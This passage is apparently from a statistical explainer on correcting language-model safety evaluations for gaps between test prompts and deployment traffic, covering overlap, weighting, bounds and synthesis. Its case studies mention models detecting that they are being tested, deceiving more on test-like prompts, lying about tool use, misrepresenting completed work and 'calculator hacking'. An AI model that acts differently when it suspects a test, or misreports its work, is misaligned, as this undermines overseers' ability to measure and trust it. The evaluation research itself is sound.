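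This works only if the developer has recorded tool use. Otherwise the agentic prompts would probably count as ordinary, the weights would average 1, and the estimate would be 0.58%. The overlap failure would become a failure of conditional exchangeability, which one cannot detect from the weights.

G-computation requires a predicted failure rate for agentic prompts, but none of the graded prompts are agentic, so the outcome model has to extrapolate. In a logistic regression with one coefficient per kind of prompt, the data can't determine the agentic coefficient. If the software drops it, agentic prompts get the predicted rate of whichever kind the developer chose as the baseline. The estimated deployment failure rate is then 0.58% with ordinary prompts as the baseline, 0.73% with sensitive prompts and 1.53% with adversarial prompts, although all three versions fit the graded prompts equally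 well. A doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because its correction averages the outcome model's errors on the graded prompts only.

Extrapolating along a continuous covariate, such as the number of tool calls, is no safer. Zivich and colleagues point out that even if researchers knew the exact relationship on the covered side of a limit, many different relationships could still hold on the other side. They split the target quantity into two parts, which for a failure rate gives

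$$\psi = (1-q)\,\psi_{\text{covered}} + q\,\psi_{\text{uncovered}},$$

where $q$ is the uncovered share of traffic. The developer can estimate everything in this equation except $\psi_{\text{uncovered}}$.

Grading a few agentic prompts turns the structural gap into a near-gap. The table shows the results when the developer adds these prompts to the original 1,000.

| Agentic prompts graded | Average true weight | Effective sample size | Change in the estimate from one agentic failure |
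|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 221 | – |
| 1 | 1.0 | 73 | 10 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | 177 | 2 points |
| 50 | 1.0 | 259 | 0.2 points |

Adding the first agentic prompt cuts the effective sample size from 221 to 73, even though the evaluation set then covers more of the traffic. A developer who chose prompts to maximise the effective sample size would remove that prompt.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

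As the developer records more characteristics, conditional exchangeability becomes more plausible but overlap becomes less plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that overlap is harder to satisfy because richer covariates predict more accurately which group a person belongs to. They write about treated and untreated patients, but the same reasoning applies to test prompts and deployment traffic.

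Suppose that several independent yes-or-no features are each present in 60% of evaluation prompts and 40% of traffic prompts. With one feature, prompts that have it get a weight of 0.67 and the rest get 1.5, so weighting loses little precision. With ten features the weights multiply, so the largest is 58, and 1,000 graded prompts have an effective sample size of about 214. The effective sample size falls to about 46 with 20 features and to less than one with 50.

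D'Amour and colleagues prove a general result about *strict overlap*, a stronger condition on which the usual confidence intervals of flexible estimators depend. It requires every prompt's probability of coming from the evaluation set, in the pooled data, to lie between some fixed $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. With $p$ covariates, strict overlap implies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_0^{(k)}-\mu_1^{(k)}\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}}.$$

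The left side is the average difference between the two groups' means. On the right, $C$ depends only on $\eta$ and the relative sizes of the groups, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix, which is large when the covariates are strongly correlated. If the covariates are independent, $\lambda$ stays roughly constant as $p$ grows, so the bound shrinks towards zero. For example, with groups of equal size, $\eta = 1\%$ and 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, the feature frequencies can differ by at most 16 percentage points on average. The bound need not shrink if most of the covariates reflect the same few underlying traits.

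A text embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network uses to represent a text. It captures more of what affects a model's response than a topic label does, but it also captures the style of whoever wrote the test prompts. D'Amour and colleagues add that if a covariate is normally distributed in both groups, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical. An embedding would therefore violate strict overlap if even one normally distributed entry had a slightly different average in the test prompts than in deployment traffic.

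Adamson and colleagues require overlap only for characteristics that modify the effect, which here means failure modifiers. The developer can ignore a punctuation habit that appears only in test prompts, provided it doesn't change how often the model fails. Tool use does change the failure rate, so ignoring it would hide the lack of overlap without fixing it.

### What the diagnostics detect

The following table shows the results of several common checks on the running example, with and without the untested agentic traffic. The classifier row assumes a pool with equal numbers of test and traffic prompts.

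| Check | No agentic traffic | 10% agentic traffic, untested |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 221 | 221 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Similarity index (1 = identical mix) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average true weight | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Traffic in groups with no graded prompts | 0% | 10% |

The simplest check is a **coverage table**, which lists the kinds of prompt in the traffic and counts the graded prompts of each kind. The developer has to take the categories from the traffic, because a list based on the evaluation set would have no row for uses the set lacks, such as agentic use. The categories can also be too broad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that an agentic session can involve hundreds of tool calls. A test containing only two-step tasks would fill the "agentic" row but leave most of that traffic uncovered.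 With many covariates, most combinations have no graded prompts, and the table no longer shows which gaps are serious.

Checking the largest weights and their share of the total can detect near-gaps, where a kind of prompt is much rarer in the evaluation than in deployment. It can't detect a kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation altogether, because that kind has no weights. The average true weight would fall, but only to 0.99 if the missing kind made up 1% of deployment prompts, and errors in the classifier used to estimate the weights could easily hide a drop that small.

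**Classifier separability.** If strict overlap holds with minimum $\eta$, then no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$, as D'Amour and colleagues prove. High accuracy is therefore evidence against overlap. GPT-5.2's test detector, which recognised nearly all traditional evaluations and rarely mistook real traffic for one, would be right about 97% of the time in an equal mix of the two, so $\eta$ could be at most about 3%. (The detector also saw the responses, which a participation model would not.)

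Low classifier accuracy does not show that overlap holds. In the running example, the untested agentic traffic raises the best possible accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because most of the traffic was already easy to tell from the evaluation set. High accuracy can also be harmless if it comes from features that don't affect failures. A more useful check is to read the traffic prompts that the classifier rates least likely to have come from the evaluation set and look for what they have in common.

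In principle, the effective sample size compares the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance of an estimate from a random sample of the target. That comparison depends on the outcome, but the usual formula uses only the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows how many approximations are needed to get from that comparison to the formula. The formula always gives a figure between 1 and the actual sample size, even when the weighted estimate has infinite variance. It also ignores where the observations lie, so one observation copied a thousand times, with equal weights, has an effective sample size of 1,000. According to *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026), a large value only indicates that the weights are not strongly concentrated.

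The formula can also greatly understate the precision of a weighted estimate. Suppose one type of failure occurs only on adversarial prompts, at the 10% rate in the running example. Before the agentic traffic appeared, the weighted estimate of its deployment rate would have been 0.020%, with a standard error of 0.0027 percentage points if the traffic shares are known exactly. A random sample of traffic would need about 278,000 prompts to match that precision, but the formula still gives 221.

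Adamson and colleagues recommend assessing whether a correction is feasible before calculating one. Researchers list the likely effect modifiers, check that both datasets record them compatibly, compare their ranges, and set a threshold for adequate data. Adamson and colleagues advise against a formal analysis if important modifiers are missing or the populations differ too much. Alternatives include describing the differences or collecting new data in the target population. A developer who followed this procedure would probably notice that the test had no tools. But Adamson and colleagues give no general threshold, and they acknowledge that setting one is difficult.

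The similarity index in the table, published by the statistician Elizabeth Tipton in 2014, is one numerical aid for judging overlap. For separate groups, it is the sum of $\sqrt{\text{test share} \times \text{traffic share}}$ over the groups. Like classifier accuracy, it summarises the whole distribution, so it barely changes when a tenth of the traffic is missing from the test.

### High effective sample size with poor coverage

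Landesberg and Narayan found a case in which the effective sample size looked excellent but the estimates were almost useless for ranking. They used the same 4,961 prompts and five chatbot versions as in their audit of cheap graders. They tested whether they could estimate the quality of four versions by reweighting stored responses from the fifth, the base model, without using the four versions' own responses. They weighted each stored response by its probability under the version being evaluated divided by its probability under the base model.

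All five versions answered the same prompts, so overlap here concerns their responses. The stored data could lack the kind of response that another version typically gives.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this with a coverage figure. For each version, they set a threshold on the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) that 90% of the version's own responses would meet. Coverage is the share of the base model's responses that also meet it. They also stabilised the weights by reducing extreme values.

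| Version | Effective sample size, raw | After stabilising | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base model | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Base model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Even with the stabilised weights, the method put only 47% of pairs of versions in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. Scoring fresh responses from each version got 94% right. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are almost equal, so the estimate is close to the plain average for the base model's own responses. In the running example, setting every weight to 1 would raise the effective sample size to 1,000 and return the estimate to the crude 5.7%.

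To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of any estimator of this type:

$$SE \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the target in some region, $\beta$ is the share of the stored data in that region, $n$ is the number of stored observations, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the region, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the two distributions differ in shape within the region. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, and stabilising the weights cannot lower it.

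Poor coverage probably explains only part of the inflation in the standard errors. Landesberg and Narayan report standard errors inflated 24 to 61 times, but with $\alpha = 0.9$ and coverage between 19% and 49%, the term $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the inflation must therefore come from the difference in shape. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. The copy of the base model should have had a raw effective sample size of about 100%, but it had 26%.

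The inequality also applies to prompts. If agentic prompts make up 10% of traffic and the developer grades five of them, then $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta n = 5$. With a 5% failure rate on agentic prompts, $\sigma$ is 0.22 and the standard error is at least 0.97 percentage points, which is more than the whole 0.59%.

### How confidence intervals fail as the shift grows

Li's simulations show that confidence intervals from poorly overlapping data can be narrow and still miss the true value. This is more dangerous than what happened in Li's crop data, where the intervals were far too wide to be useful but 98% of them contained the value calculated from the full dataset.

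In the simplest simulation, the target population has one covariate with a standard normal distribution. The experiment has 100 observations whose covariate is normal with mean $-\theta$ and variance $1-\theta$, so the shift grows with $\theta$. Overlap formally holds at every level of shift, because a normal distribution gives every range of values some probability. Li estimated an average treatment effect 1,000 times at each level, using a doubly robust weighted estimator.

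| Shift $\theta$ | Nominal 95% intervals containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | 87.7% | 0.427 |
| 0.4 | 75.8% | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 0.462 |
| 0.7 | 32.7% | 0.471 |

Coverage fell by nearly two thirds while the intervals widened by only 11%. At $\theta = 0.7$, about 16% of the target population has a covariate value above 1, but an experiment of 100 observations contains on average only 0.1 observations there. Most experiments therefore have no observations in that region, and their standard errors are calculated entirely from observations outside it. At $\theta = 0.5$ and above, the estimator would have infinite variance even if the researcher knew the true weights.

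Li estimated treatment effects on a continuous outcome, so the percentages don't carry over directly to safety evaluations. But a developer whose test contains hardly any long agentic tasks has the same problem. Li's own estimator doesn't use weights, so its coverage stayed at about 92%, but it estimates a somewhat different quantity when its model is wrong.

### WildChat and the agentic gap

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public archive of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, can stand in for a company's private traffic. They randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A model-based grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with estimates from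 OpenAI's real traffic.

Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is good for conversations two to three years old, given that the failure rates spanned four orders of magnitude. More recent conversations gave better predictions. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, only a little better than chance.

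Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which the grader used to judge misaligned behaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning, the average error in the misaligned behaviour categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of those models the same way. Two tests with very different prompts can therefore produce nearly the same ranking. However, they did not compare either ranking with failure rates in deployment, and they used an OpenAI model to judge the WildChat replies.

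The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This figure and the threefold overall average must be different kinds of average, because if six of 19 categories were wrong by a factor of 37 and the rest were perfect, the overall average would exceed 12. Sheahan and Carroll call the agentic figures "raw" errors, and a raw ratio can become very large when a failure is almost absent from one of the datasets.

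Missing overlap is a plausible cause. Sheahan and Carroll say that datasets like WildChat largely lack the contexts behind agentic failures. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying more of WildChat would not add coverage of tools that did not exist in 2024.

But errors in the same categories also occurred with recent traffic, where the prompts were much closer to those in deployment. For GPT-5.4, the replay of recent conversations predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search) per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The prediction for lying about tools was much closer, at 198 compared with a real figure of 207. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recent conversations, which removes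 any shift in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers attribute them to differences between the replay and the live product, including how tools behaved, and calculate that a perfect replay would have left no prediction off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

The WildChat replays probably had some of the same technical problem, so the factor of 37 probably reflects more than missing overlap. Sheahan and Carroll also did not reweight WildChat to match current traffic, so some of the error may come from differences in the mix of conversations that standardisation could have corrected. To separate these causes, OpenAI could divide its recent traffic into conversations that resemble something in WildChat and conversations that don't, then calculate the prediction error for each group.

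## What can still be said about traffic the test set does not cover?

In the running example, 10% of the traffic is agentic tool use, and the evaluation set contains none of it. The corrected failure rate on the other 90% is 0.59%, so the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.59\% + 0.1\,r = 0.53\% + 0.1\,r,$$

where $r$ is the unknown failure rate on agentic prompts. The developer can leave $r$ out of the report, assume something about it, or measure it.

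Recording more covariates will not reveal $r$. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, illustrates this with a programme that gave cash grants to young adults in northern Uganda. Among applicants, a grant increased vocational training by an estimated 337 hours. Weighting the applicants to resemble the region's wider population lowered the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed an application and passed a screening, so even a perfect measure of motivation would not have provided data on people too unmotivated to apply.

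### Reporting only the covered traffic

The developer can narrow the target population to the traffic that the test covers, report a failure rate of 0.59% on prompts without tool use, and state that the other 10% of traffic is untested. This requires no assumption about agentic prompts.

A reader who takes 0.59% as the overall rate is assuming that agentic prompts also fail 0.59% of the time. The resulting error is the uncovered share multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates:

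$$\psi - \psi_{\text{covered}} = q\,(\psi_{\text{uncovered}} - \psi_{\text{covered}}).$$

Huang derives a similar expression for treatment effects and suggests two ways to judge how serious the error might be. One is to calculate how unusual the omitted group would have to be to change the conclusion. If the developer would postpone the release at an overall rate above 1%, the decision changes once $r$ exceeds 4.7%.

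The other is to use the groups in the study as benchmarks. Sensitive prompts fail 1.5 percentage points more often than the rest of the covered traffic. If agentic prompts failed more often than the covered traffic by the same margin, the overall rate would be 0.74%. Adversarial prompts fail 9.4 points more often than the rest, and that margin would give 1.53%. The developer still has to justify its choice of which group is the better guide to agentic prompts.

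Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, object that narrowing the target does not settle the practical decision. A clinic that learns only how well a service works for men must still decide whether to offer it to women. If it offers the service only to men, women may miss out on something that would have helped them. A developer may find it easier to withhold an untested feature. If nobody had tested the model's tools, the developer could release the model without them until somebody did, and the test set would then cover all the traffic.

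### Dropping the covariate

If the developer ignores tool use, overlap returns and the estimated failure rate is 0.58%. This estimate applies to all traffic, as the developer wanted, but it depends on the assumption that agentic prompts fail as often as ordinary ones.

The evaluation set can't support that assumption, because it contains no agentic prompts to compare with the others. Evidence for the assumption has to come from another source, such as an earlier model's failures.

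Dropping a continuous covariate also discards what the data show within the covered range. In one simulation of HIV treatment by Zivich and colleagues, narrowing the target population gave an estimate 19% below the true effect in the full population, and dropping the covariate gave an estimate 24% below it.

### Trimming the weights

Trimming handles near-gaps by removing or shrinking the few very large weights they produce. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the target population into people the study could not have included, people it was very unlikely to include, and people it represents well. They estimate the effect for the well-represented group by weighting, then use a sensitivity analysis to extend the conclusion to the whole target population.

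It is difficult to draw the line between "very unlikely" and "well represented". Lu and Basu choose what share of the target population to keep, say 90%, and set the cutoff to match. They argue that representation is relative, since a study that over-represents some groups must under-represent others. The cutoff is still the analyst's choice, so the analyst should report who it excludes.

Suppose the developer has graded five agentic prompts. Each has a weight of about 20, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary prompt. If the developer removes the five, the estimate returns to 0.59% and applies to 90% of the traffic.

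A milder option is to cap the weights, for example at 10. A single agentic failure then moves the estimate by about 1 point instead of 2, and the agentic prompts' contribution to the standard error falls from 0.97 to 0.51 points if $r$ is 5%. But the capped weights correspond to traffic that is 5.2% agentic, not 10%, so the estimate would average 0.82% when the true rate is 1.03%. Capping therefore gives a more precise estimate for a mix of traffic that doesn't exist, and the developer would have to describe that mix so that readers could interpret the figure.

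### Bounds

A failure rate can't be below 0% or above 100%. Putting those two values in place of $r$ gives an overall rate between 0.53% and 10.53%, with no assumption about agentic prompts at all. (Both limits still depend on the estimate for the covered traffic, which has its own sampling error.)

The width of this interval always equals the uncovered share of traffic, so even a small gap matters when failures are rare. If only 1% of traffic is uncovered, the upper limit is still about 1.6%, nearly three times the covered rate. The lower limit is more informative, because the overall rate can't be much lower than the covered rate.

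Narrowing the interval requires an assumption. If the developer assumes that the model fails on no more than 5% of agentic prompts, the upper limit on the overall failure rate falls to 1.03%. Each percentage point added to the assumed maximum raises that limit by 0.1 percentage points, so a reader who finds 5% too optimistic can substitute another figure.

An assumption about smoothness can give a maximum failure rate for traffic the test set does not cover. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) study how to predict the results of a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. They assume a limit on how fast the average outcome changes with the covariates, then calculate the highest and lowest results consistent with that limit and the data. In two partly simulated examples, their bounds were valid and narrower than those calculated without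 the smoothness assumption.

Suppose a test includes tasks with up to five tool calls, and tasks with five calls fail 2% of the time. If each extra call can change the failure rate by at most half a percentage point, tasks with ten calls fail at most 4.5% of the time. That limit is an assumption about tasks the test doesn't cover. The method also needs a covered case close enough to start from, and a test without any tools has none.

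Zivich and colleagues used medical knowledge to set limits in a study of women with HIV. They wanted to know how much two drugs raised the count of CD4 immune cells compared with one drug. The trial included women with starting counts from 124 to 771, which covered 71% of the target population. Another 20% had lower counts and 9% had higher ones. From earlier drug studies, the researchers assumed an effect between −20 and 150 for women below the range, and between −20 and 100 for women above it. With an estimated effect of 78 in the covered group, the limits are roughly

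$$0.71 \times 78 + 0.20 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times (-20) \approx 50,$$

$$0.71 \times 78 + 0.20 \times 150 + 0.09 \times 100 \approx 94.$$

The following table compares this result, from Zivich and colleagues, with the alternatives.

| Approach | Estimated gain in CD4 count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected trial result | 41 | 5 to 77 |
| Target narrowed to covered women | 78 | 41 to 115 |
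| Starting CD4 count dropped | 64 | 18 to 110 |
| Extrapolation | 51 | −47 to 150 |
| Bounds from earlier drug studies | 50 to 94 | 23 to 120 |

The bounds support the conclusion that two drugs are better than one, although they don't give a single estimate. Extrapolation gives an estimate, but its interval is too wide to rule out harm. Nobody knows the true effect in the full population, so we can't tell from this example which approach came closest.

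### Extrapolation and synthesis

Extrapolation applies the fitted outcome model to traffic the test set does not cover. Zivich and colleagues tested it in simulations of HIV treatment, with a trial that excluded patients with CD4 counts above 300. When the benefit kept growing along the same straight line above 300, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the benefit stopped growing at 300 and shrank above 800, extrapolation overestimated the effect by 22%, and the intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. The relationship was a straight line below 300 in both cases, so the trial data could not show whether it changed above 300.

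Their alternative is *synthesis*. It uses a statistical model where there are data, and a simulation model built from outside information where there are none. For the developer, a simple version would be

$$\operatorname{logit} m(\text{agentic}) = \operatorname{logit} m(\text{ordinary}) + \beta,$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The evaluation set supplies the failure rate on ordinary prompts, and $\beta$ comes from elsewhere. Suppose an earlier model's odds of failure were between 4 and 10 times as high on agentic prompts as on ordinary ones. The new model's agentic failure rate would then be between 2.0% and 4.8%, and its overall rate between 0.73% and 1.01%.

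This calculation uses the ordinary failure rate twice, and that rate depends on a single observed failure. With two failures instead of one, the predicted agentic rate would be between 3.9% and 9.2%. The developer could avoid relying on that one failure by simulating agentic failures from their causes, for instance by multiplying the chance that a tool breaks by the chance that the model conceals it.

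To include uncertainty about $\beta$, the analyst gives it a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The analyst then repeatedly draws a value of $\beta$ and a set of parameters for the statistical model, resamples the target population, and recalculates the estimate. The middle 95% of these estimates form an interval. It reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the outside information, so it isn't a confidence interval in the usual sense.

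Zivich and colleagues demonstrated the method on a trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. Some messages offered a self-sampling kit that people could order online, and others directed them to a walk-in clinic. The researchers deleted the women's data to create a gap in the data, then estimated the kit's effect for a simulated clinic whose patients were 57% women. Among the 1,016 men, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those directed to a clinic.

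Narrowing the target to men overestimated the kit's effect, and so did dropping gender from the analysis, because the kit was less effective for women. Synthesis with accurate information about women gave almost the same estimate as the full trial, though less precisely. Synthesis also overestimated the effect when the researchers reversed the sign of that information.

They then simulated 2,000 trials of 1,000 men each, for a clinic that was two thirds women. The true effect was 21.7 percentage points.

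| Approach (all with G-computation) | Average error, points | Average interval width, points | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target narrowed to men | 10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Gender dropped | 10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Synthesis, no difference between men and women | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4% |
| Synthesis, wide range centred on no difference | 7.8 | 43.0 | 100% |
| Synthesis, accurate information | −0.2 | 16.8 | 98% |
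| Synthesis, information with the wrong sign | 20.5 | 16.3 | 0% |

The first three rows are nearly identical because all three approaches use men to represent women. Zivich and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that synthesis relies on stronger assumptions than its rivals. Dropping gender also assumes a value for the difference between men and women, but fixes it at zero with no uncertainty. With synthesis, an analyst who knows very little about the difference can at least use a wide range of values.

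But the accurate information came from a second simulated trial, with 2,000 participants drawn from the same kind of population as the clinic's. A developer with equally good evidence about agentic prompts would already know most of what they wanted to find out. Evidence about an earlier model is weaker, because failure modifiers differ between models, and the last row shows the result when such evidence is misleading.

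### Grading prompts from the gap

AI developers can often do something that the HIV researchers could not, which is to go back and collect the missing data. Suppose the developer grades 300 agentic prompts that are representative of agentic traffic, and finds no failures. The 95% upper limit on $r$ is the value for which 300 passes in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 1.0\%.$$

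The overall rate is then at most about 0.63%, before allowing for sampling error in the other 90% of the traffic. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of prompts.

| Agentic prompts graded, no failures | Upper limit on agentic rate | Upper limit on overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.53% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.83% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.56% |

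Grading the first 30 prompts removes about nine tenths of the worst-case interval, while going from 300 to 1,000 lowers the limit by only 0.07 points. By then, the main uncertainty is the failure rate on ordinary prompts, so grading more of those would help more.

The result is useful even if the model fails. With 15 failures in 300, the agentic failure rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 8%. The overall rate would be between about 0.8% and 1.3%, again ignoring error elsewhere.

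All of this depends on the 300 prompts being representative, with long sessions as common as they are in real use. The developer can sample real sessions if users already have the feature, but a new feature has no traffic to sample, so someone has to guess how people will use it.

### Rewriting test prompts

Developers can also try to close a gap by making their existing prompts look more like real ones. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) started with 371 role-playing scenarios that tempt a model to deceive someone. They scored how much each prompt resembled real use rather than a test, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven conversational versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the most realistic-scoring one if it scored better than the original. They then gave the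 original and rewritten prompts to six models.

On average, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points after rewriting, while honest answers rose by 12.6 points and refusals by 12.8. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activity the probe reads, and by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points for the smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B. The models gave more deceptive answers on the original test, which suggests that its scores are pessimistic for these prompts, although Xiong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are optimistic upper limits.

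The rewriting closed only a small part of the gap. It raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as realistic from 14.8% to 26.4%.

The rewritten prompts also probably did not test the same thing as the originals. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed in character and invented technical problems, which the grader marked as deceptive. In the rewritten version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell their manager, and the model recommends honesty.

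The original measures whether a model will act out a deceptive character, and the rewrite measures what advice it gives. Some of the fall in deception probably comes from that change rather than from any change in whether the model suspects a test. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that the intent was the same, but the task still differs. As a control, they made random changes to sentences, which left the probe's scores almost unchanged. This did not test whether changing the task alone would alter the answers.

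To help predict a deployment rate, a rewritten prompt has to resemble something users send, but it doesn't have to be the same test as the original. People probably ask chatbots how to explain a missed deadline more often than they set up a formal role-play. The developer needs to grade the new responses instead of carrying over the failure rate from the originals, and to give the rewritten prompts their own covariates and weights.

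Some prompts will look like tests however well someone writes them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion of the task from its suspicion of the environment, using real coding sessions from inside the UK's AI Security Institute for comparison. It warns that the task may reveal the test, because many of the risks under study arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. Rewriting a prompt can make the environment more realistic, but the task would still be rare in deployment.

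Measuring the improvement is also difficult. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a ten-point scale that gives the top score when a model states, unprompted, that it is in a test and gives its reasons. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it could score much lower.

### Keeping a difficult test separate

Drug toxicity data also have a structural gap. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) discusses computer models that predict whether a compound will be toxic. These models learn from compounds that companies chose to test, and there is little or no outcome data on those that chemists rejected on safety grounds. Generative AI is now proposing compounds similar to the rejected ones, and reweighting the old results can't supply outcomes that nobody measured.

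Dunn and Beltran propose a framework, REGARD, in which researchers run new tests on the neglected compounds when a safety model would substantially influence decisions. Researchers typically fill such a challenge set with compounds from the neglected region, so it may not represent what the AI will propose. Under REGARD, they therefore report the challenge result separately, and do not describe it as the result for the intended use, if overlap is inadequate, the weights are unstable, or the results may not carry over between compounds with the same recorded features.

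Dunn and Beltran wrote the rule for comparing ways of making decisions, and they have yet to test the framework, but the rule is easy to apply to failure rates in a safety evaluation. Suppose the model fails on 12% of the developer's 200 deliberately difficult agentic tasks. The report should give 0.59% for the covered traffic, 12% for the difficult tasks, and no estimate for agentic traffic as a whole. Combining the figures as $0.53\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 1.73\%$ would treat the difficult tasks as typical of agentic traffic.

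### What to try first

An evaluator should begin with the failure rate on covered traffic, the uncovered share and the worst-case bounds on the overall rate, because these require no new data and no assumptions about failures in uncovered traffic. If the decision would be the same at both bounds, no further analysis is needed. With a release threshold of 1%, an interval from 0.53% to 10.53% leaves the decision open because it contains the threshold.

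The next step is to grade prompts from the gap. The overall rate stays below 1% as long as $r$ is below 4.7%. If a representative sample of 300 agentic prompts produced at most seven failures, the 95% upper limit on $r$ would be below 4.7%. This calculation again ignores the error in the covered rate, which is large here. If the feature has no users yet, the evaluator can write or rewrite prompts to imitate the expected use, report the result separately, and recommend withholding the feature if the remaining uncertainty is too great.

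Assumptions come after that. A stated maximum for $r$ is the easiest to check and to dispute. Synthesis makes sense if there is good evidence from an earlier model or a similar product. Trimming is worth considering only for a near-gap that the evaluator can't fill with more prompts. Dropping the covariate and extrapolating should both come last, because each produces a single figure for all traffic without showing that a tenth of it was never tested.

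## How well have corrected rates worked for language models?

Few researchers have compared a corrected estimate for a language model with a known answer. Their tests cover ratings of chatbot conversations, scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users volunteer. Correction worked well in some tests and made the estimate worse in others. None of the tests measured a safety failure rate in deployment.

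### Ratings of chatbot conversations

Guerdan and colleagues tried to predict, from one group of people's ratings of a set of conversations, the average rating that a different group would give to different conversations. They used two public datasets.

- PRISM supplied 1,000 real conversations, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. In the source conversations, researchers had asked users to raise controversial subjects. In the target conversations, users had no such instructions.
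- DICES supplied conversations rated for harmfulness from 1 to 4. Safety experts had flagged the source conversations for a single type of harm and the target conversations for several.

The raters differed as well. At the largest shift, 65% of the source raters had a college degree, compared with 38% of the target raters, whose traits followed the US census. Some source ratings were missing, more often for some conversations than others.

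The covariates were the raters' traits and 15 numbers summarising the text of each exchange. The outcome model also used *persona ratings*, a language model's predictions of how a person with given traits would rate a reply. The table shows average results over many combinations of shift, missing ratings and persona quality.

| Method | PRISM error (100-point scale) | PRISM 95% intervals containing the truth | DICES error (4-point scale) | DICES 95% intervals containing the truth |
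|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome regression | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weight components fitted separately | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz regression | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The Riesz version removed about two thirds of the uncorrected error on PRISM and four fifths on DICES. Its 95% intervals had close to the intended coverage on PRISM, but on DICES they missed the true value about one time in seven instead of one in twenty.

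Outcome regression also reduced the error, but its intervals almost never contained the true value. Guerdan and colleagues calculated those intervals from the spread of the predictions, which leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted model. A developer who bootstrapped only the traffic prompts, and not the graded ones, would leave out the same uncertainty.

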